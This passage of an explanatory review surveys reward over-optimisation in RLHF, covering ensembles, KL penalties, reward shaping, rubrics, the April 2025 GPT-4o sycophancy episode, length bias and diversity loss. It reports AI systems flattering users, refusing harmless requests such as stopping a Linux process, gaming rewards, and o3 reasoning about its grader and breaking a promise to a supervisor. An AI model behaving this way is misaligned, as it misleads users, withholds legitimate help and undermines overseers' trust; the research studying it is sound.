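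A gold reward model stands in for human labellers, but it omits one of the main sources of error. It always labels pairs according to its own scores, whereas a person may choose a response that only appears to meet their needs. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Some evidence does come from human comparisons, though. Lambert reproduces a 2022 result from Anthropic, whose researchers split a set of them in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one reward model, its gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples.

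### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs outside PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses, and a later section covers the same divergence under written rubrics. For DPO and its relatives, Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits GPT-4 win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fits about as well. The evidence for a peak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either formula.

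Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. Their argument starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so a policy cannot gain more than it would by finding the best of those 2M. If the qualities of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, this gives

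gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Leaving p aside, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also gives a rule for how far to optimise, which is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the policy keeps moving but the data can't tell it where to go.

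To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Returns from more comparisons clearly diminish steeply, but these results barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. The larger proxies did favour √(log M). The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule for setting the divergence still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

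### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, but no answer was longer than 300 words. A reward model trained on these comparisons may keep adding points for length at 800 words, where people would prefer a shorter answer. Added length would then raise the score while making the answer worse, so the error would no longer be random noise on top of quality.

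A KL penalty is meant to prevent reward from rising while quality falls by keeping the policy near familiar responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Raising the total probability of a set of responses from q to p adds about p · log(p / q) to the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reward error is heavy-tailed, so that a response from the reference model has an error above t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of 10^−12. A policy that writes such responses once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a divergence of about 0.02. A policy that instead writes responses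 with errors above a million, once in 100,000 attempts, also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases nearly all responses are the same as before, so users see no benefit.

When the error has a light tail, this strategy requires a large divergence. For example, if the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the first of these policies needs a divergence of about 10.

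Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for rewards that depend only on the finished text. If the errors make the reward heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under any limit on divergence. As the limit approaches zero, the true quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. These policies exist, but training may never find them, for the same reason that it would never find the high-scoring string of gibberish described earlier.

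They also prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward for a divergence of about 13, too little to make the exploit worthwhile. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, though they could not search every string.

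Light tails alone would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality are probably not independent, and that responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad. They give an example in which a slight dependence is enough to make selection fail. The reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, but it scores very good and very bad responses exactly and is noisy about middling ones. Selecting hard enough for high reward then almost always picks middling responses with large positive errors.

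### Stopping early and penalising divergence

One way to avoid the fall in quality is to stop training at the peak. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Policies at the same divergence had the same gold reward whatever the penalty, and a stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. Lambert, however, writes in a textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could depend on the training settings.

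A KL penalty is useful even as a form of early stopping. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with an entropy bonus that uses no reference model. Training was stable with a well-tuned KL penalty but fragile with the entropy bonus. The right amount of divergence varied with model size, so developers can't copy the setting from one model to another. They have to find the point where quality peaks. The training reward keeps rising past that point, so they have to measure quality separately, with people or with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

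A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent useful learning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) eliminated over-optimisation with a penalty of 0.2 alone, but the policy's final gold reward was considerably lower. When they combined several reward models, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss in performance.

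### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Each model learned slightly different errors, so a response that exploits one model's errors may get an ordinary score from the other four. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

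| Poem | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean still ranks poem A higher because of a single mistaken score, while the two cautious rules rank poem B higher. In experiments with a gold reward model and 25% of labels deliberately wrong, best-of-n over-optimised with the mean but not with the cautious rules, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over single reward models. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

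Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained network would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five networks from scratch and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores differed much more on a trained policy's responses, especially between reward models built from different pretrained networks.

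Combining reward models from different pretrained networks helped. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretrained network, and 90% with an ensemble from five. All three figures may be too high, because the summaries were compared using another reward model trained on the same comparisons.

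But the ensembles failed wherever all their members made the same mistake. In one test, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In another test, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extend the same pattern in the same direction, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

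Averaging reward models reduces their random errors but not the errors they share. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of 0.5, averaging 100 reward models reduces the random error to 0.1 and leaves the shared error at 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for trained policies. The gold reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n as the number of reward models n grows, provided the models are unbiased. If they share a bias, training instead approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

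Ensembles of judges have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models evaluated a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but in long runs it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

If very high scores are the least trustworthy, another option is to make them worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and put the difference through the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model:

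reward = σ(r − r_reference)

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats the reference one. It rises fastest when the two are equally good and levels off as it approaches 1.

Two responses might score 4 and 10 points above the reference. If the reference model writes them equally often and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1, the best policy for the raw scores writes the second about 10^26 times as often as the first. With the shaped rewards, 0.982 and 0.99995, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Shaping does not change the ranking, so if the second response is an exploit, it still gets the higher reward, but the policy has little to gain by moving towards it. Shaping also shrinks genuine differences between very good responses, which slows learning in the way that Razin and colleagues describe.

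Fu and colleagues used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model and compared it with the model before training. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score from a reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% |
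| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ of the difference from a reference response | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed. Its limits move with the running mean, so they probably rose with the policy's scores and never capped the reward.

The table exaggerates the benefit of shaping because it shows each run after one full pass through the prompts, long after the run with raw scores had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping does little to improve the best version saved during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops, and the reward levels off, which helps indicate when to stop. In further experiments, shaping prevented collapses with two Gemma models and a Llama model. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse even with raw scores, and shaping had a smaller effect with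 GRPO, which has no value network for extreme rewards to destabilise.

Limiting the reward to a range such as 0 to 1 also rules out the heavy-tailed case, because it leaves no extreme values to exploit. Kwa and colleagues warn that such limits can introduce a new misspecification when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a program that trades shares would lose its incentive to avoid a huge loss. This seems a minor worry for a single poem or explanation, but a serious error in medical advice is more like the trading program's huge loss.

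### Fresh comparisons

The remedies so far leave the reward model's mistakes in place. Developers can correct some of them by collecting comparisons between the policy's current responses, retraining the reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the constants stay the same in each round, the final gold reward rises by

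β · d · log k

The second round therefore adds 0.69 · β · d, and the fourth only 0.29 · β · d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*) tested four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a gold reward model, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method they tried. These results agree with the prediction of diminishing returns, but not closely enough to confirm the formula.

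Collecting comparisons of the policy's current responses improves the reward model even without more training data. Reward models trained only on the newest comparisons did much better than the first-round model, though they used no more data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds, which gave four times as much data, worked best.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model and training it against the improved reward model. When they instead continued from the latest policy, policies that had over-optimised in the early rounds did not recover, even with a better reward model. Their responses had become less varied, so later rounds had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

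## Flattery, length, refusals and sameness in chat models

Over-optimisation shows up as a falling score from a gold reward model. Users of chat models complain of more specific habits: assistants flatter them, write too much, refuse harmless requests or keep telling the same few jokes. The reward could cause each habit, but so could the pretraining text, the supervised examples or a company's product decisions. The evidence that the reward is responsible is strongest for length, because researchers have changed the reward and observed the effect, and weakest for refusals.

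### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished on 25 April. To limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) late on 27 April. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

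The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it on its own. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and does not give the signals' weights or results from a run without the thumbs data.

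An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately could together make a model flatter users. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward signal and 0.2 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. The reference model writes both equally often, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. With the primary signal alone, the optimal policy gives the candid reply 98% of the time. If thumbs ratings make up 15% of the reward, the candid rate falls to 92%, a drop testers could easily miss. If three such changes raise the thumbs share to 45%, the candid rate falls to 38%.

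The first failure was therefore probably in the reward, which stopped favouring the behaviour that OpenAI wanted. Evaluation should have caught this. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it.

OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test probably shared the new reward's errors. Users could give flattering replies a thumbs-up in the test, as they had in training.

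Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. The other tests had given good results, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users who tried it had responded well. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

Some users may really have wanted the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, attributes the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up can accurately record that someone enjoyed a reply but still be a poor guide to whether the advice helped them.

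OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

### Whether raters reward flattery

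Researchers had documented the problem well before this update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or argument when users said they liked it or had written it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

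Sharma and colleagues tested whether human comparisons encourage flattery. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and used these features to predict which response labellers preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of labellers' preferences. But no single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful responses.

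The researchers next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Across 266 misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the bias, because the correction gave no explanation and the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

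Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. With best-of-n selection, assistants endorsed fewer wrong answers and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when each effect occurs. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Their result for the best policy under a KL penalty can be written as

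odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m_agree / m_correct

where m is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's responses of that kind. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model now agrees 40% of the time. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 responses, the same reward would raise that to less than three in 1,000. Training of this kind amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

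Shapira and colleagues then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model that gives correcting responses higher scores on most prompts can therefore still increase flattery on many others.

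As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level is β · log(m_agree / m_correct), which is 0.1 in the example. They have not tested this penalty in training. It needs a detector of agreement, whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.

They also conjecture that bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because a rater who shares the misconception may prefer responses that confirm it. This would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, since the person who presses it usually wrote the prompt.

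### Flattery before preference training

If preference training amplifies sycophancy, models must already be somewhat sycophantic before it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table shows the published scores as percentages, averaged across the three models.

| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised examples | After preference training | Final model |
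|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

The largest increase in sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the score for advice by about 31 points. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in its last training stage, which used verifiable rewards and no human preferences.

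These results are good evidence that preference training is not necessary for sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, without a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The supervised stage may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. OpenAI, for example, uses supervised responses written by people or by existing models, and those models may already flatter users.

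The table's first row is surprising because the base models dropped correct answers most often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found nearly the opposite with 13 versions of models from five families. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and had a language model judge free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the model's probability for each option directly.

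Yao and colleagues also distinguish how far a claim moves a model from how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Both can be measured in log-odds. If a base model favours the right answer by 1 and a user's claim moves it by 1.5 towards a wrong one, its answer changes. If a chat model favours the right answer by 4 and the claim moves it by 3, its answer stays the same. Counting changed answers would make the chat model look less easily influenced, although the claim moved it twice as far.

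With this method, they found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Some of this deference is sensible, since a professor's answer is better evidence. It is harder to defend what appeared after further training, when most of the models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones if an objection named another answer. Some of the trained models had received only supervised training, so this result does not show that human preferences are the cause either.

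### Length as a reward

The case against the reward is much clearer for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of task. They sorted responses into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had improved within each group. Any remaining gain came from writing longer responses. They also repeated the training without a reward model, using only

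reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, for example, a 78-token answer earns 0.5. The win rates below are against the model before PPO, with OpenAI models simulating human judges.

| Task | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from the web | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
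| Technical questions | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Overall, the learned reward models did no better than a rule that ignored the responses' content. The judges' preferences still depended on more than length. On the web questions, the length reward produced answers of 118 tokens on average, which won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but these won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

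The researchers trace the problem mainly to the reward models. People comparing answers to web questions favoured longer ones only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. When the researchers balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so most of what this reward model had learned was tied to length. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty, often shortened responses, but the responses were still longer than before training and received lower rewards.

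Longer answers can be more informative, so some of the preference for them may be justified. But a judge that shares the reward model's bias will also overrate padding. AlpacaEval 2 now corrects for this by estimating which model would have won if the responses had been equally long. The correction nearly doubled the lead of Umer and colleagues' method, for example, but it does not remove a judge's preference for headings or for lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues' policy learned to overuse.

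A larger reward model can also keep length in check, as it did in Nvidia's comparison of four sizes.

### Refusing harmless requests

In 2023, many people criticised Meta's Llama 2 chat models for refusing innocent requests that contained alarming words. A common test was to ask how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert reproduces a reply in which the model declined to harm "Linux processes or any other living being", then suggested learning about several tools, including the command that stops a process. Later that year, Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about Python processes.

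A reward for safety could produce this behaviour. Suppose every training prompt containing the word "kill" asks about violence, and labellers always prefer the refusal. A reward model that penalises any helpful answer to a prompt containing "kill" fits these comparisons as well as one that distinguishes killing a person from killing a program. The comparisons can separate the two models only if they also include harmless prompts with the same word. Safety data may also teach the reward model little about helpfulness, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found with harmlessness labels.

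Even a reward model that understands its uncertainty may favour refusal. Say that a useful answer to a harmless request earns 1, an answer to a harmful request costs 9, and a refusal earns 0. If h is the probability that a request is harmful, answering has an expected reward of

(1 − h) − 9h = 1 − 10h

The best policy refuses whenever h is above 10%. If the word "kill" makes a group of requests look 15% likely to be harmful, the model refuses all of them, although 85 of every 100 are harmless. The excessive refusals here result from the developer's choice of penalty and the model's failure to tell the requests apart.

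Any of these mechanisms could have caused the refusals, and the two transcripts do not show which one did. Lambert argues that blaming the training method is inaccurate, because developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and other abilities. System prompts also affected both replies, and some chat services now use separate filters that can block a request before the main model receives it. Such refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the harms they guard against and built tests for over-refusal. The usual remedy is to change the training data, which fits the explanation that early models were trained on too few harmless requests containing alarming words.

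### The same few answers

A chat model can also give good answers that are too similar. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but produced less varied outputs. A developer may accept this trade-off for medical questions but not for fiction.

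An average reward does not measure variety, but that does not explain where a particular model loses it. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in each token's prediction from variety among complete responses, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. A model can therefore assign probability to many possible next words and still produce stories with the same plot, so a single measure of variety could miss the problem.

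How much variety a model loses in post-training depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tests 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. Two lines of these models went through the same sequence of supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning but on different data, and they lost different amounts of variety. The study also finds that the loss is in the models' weights and does not come from the format of their written reasoning.

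Human raters could contribute by preferring familiar wording. Suppose the reward for equally good jokes includes a small bonus, a · log π_ref(y), for being likely under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β)

With a and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2, so three jokes that the reference model tells 60%, 30% and 10% of the time would end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. Raters with this bias would choose a joke over one that is half as likely only 52% of the time, which could easily go unnoticed in a dataset of comparisons. To test for the bias, researchers would have to compare responses of equal quality and then train policies with and without it. The Olmo 3 results are not such a test, because a difference in data can involve much more than raters' tastes.

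### Models that reason about the grader

A policy can flatter or pad its answers without any beliefs about how it is scored, because such answers earned more reward in training. A model may instead form beliefs about its grader and act on them, which researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) presents a way to measure this behaviour and studies versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version from late in training reasoned about this and answered 4.

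Such reasoning is suggestive, but a model might recognise the stray text as a test, or act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style:

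gap = rate(grader prefers it, users do not) − rate(users prefer it, grader does not)

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader and users, because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might adopt the style on the assumption that users wanted it too. Other pairs of model copies learned about conflicts with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour generally grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

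They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish a coding task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
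|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The levels are less informative than the gap, because exposure to so many documents about honesty may have made both copies more honest. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point.

The method also gave the expected results on models with known habits. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for each. The average gap was 86 points in another version that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original model. Reward-seeking is distinct from reward hacking. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking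 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward.

The results are convincing evidence that this training run made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, but they do not show that such beliefs led GPT-4o to flatter people. The experiments covered coding and related agent tasks, used models without safety training, and mostly concerned a grader for verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

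If a chat model did seek reward in this way, sycophancy tests like those OpenAI added in 2025 could give false reassurance. The model might answer candidly when it believed a grader was checking for flattery, but flatter users when it believed their approval determined its reward.

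## Written criteria as the reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt that anyone can read before training starts. A learned reward model comes with no such list, so Singhal and colleagues had to run a series of experiments to find out that one such model mostly measured length.

A language model usually writes the criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. A judge then decides whether each response sampled from the policy meets each criterion. The response's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets, between 0 and 1, and the rest of training proceeds as usual.

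### From criteria to a score

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for the main side effects and 2 for advising the user to see a doctor if the pain persists. A short, accurate answer that gives only the dose earns 5 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.50. A long answer that covers all three earns 1.00 even if it contains a false claim, because the rubric has no criterion for false claims.

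The developer can add a criterion with a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers both kinds of weight:

reward = [Σ w · g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A response therefore earns points for avoiding something undesirable. The table adds "contains a false claim" with a weight of −6.

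| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the main side effects | +3 | No | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor | +2 | No | Yes |
| Contains a false claim | −6 | No | Yes |
| Reward without the last criterion | | 5/10 = 0.50 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Reward with the last criterion | | 11/16 = 0.69 | 10/16 = 0.63 |

The short answer now scores higher, but only because the 6-point penalty exceeds the combined 5 points for the side effects and the doctor's visit. With a penalty of 4, the long answer would still score higher. A yes-or-no criterion also deducts the same 6 points for a wrong date as for a dangerous claim about mixing the drug with alcohol.

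*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical example. A 65 kg man has severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 2 to 4 for each of four other criteria. Its only negative criterion, failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, has a weight of −1. A response that recommends the full 780 still gets the points for the formula.

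A verifiable reward for a maths problem fits the same scheme, as a rubric with one criterion and no need for a judge's opinion.

### How much rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using reference answers as a guide. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that method, the judge used the rubric to give a single overall rating, with no fixed rule for combining the criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

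A smaller experiment helps to explain the medical gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
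| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. Rubrics written by language models did as well as human ones when the models had a reference answer. However, HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, which gives a model trained on rubrics an advantage. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but does not reflect this advantage.

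The trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without criteria describing mistakes to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used criteria to build training pairs for DPO. For each of 130,000 user requests, a language model looked at responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. A judge then scored two new responses on every item from 0 to 100. To reduce noise, each score was the average of 25 attempts. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and marked the response with the higher weighted average as preferred.

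The best evidence for the checklists comes from a comparison with a run that used the same judge without them. On InFoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, the starting model met 78.1% of requirements. Training lowered this to 76.1% without checklists and raised it to 84.1% with them. Checklists were the only source of feedback in the study that improved scores on all five benchmarks.

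These results don't fully support the claim in the title. The reward model ArmoRM reached 83.5% on InFoBench, and another, Skywork, beat the checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Three of the five benchmarks test whether a response satisfies stated constraints, which is what a checklist records. In Jiang, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a rubric judge did no better than a reward model across five open-ended benchmarks. The rubric judge averaged 28.3 and the reward model 28.8 for a 3-billion-parameter policy, and 37.2 and 37.3 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

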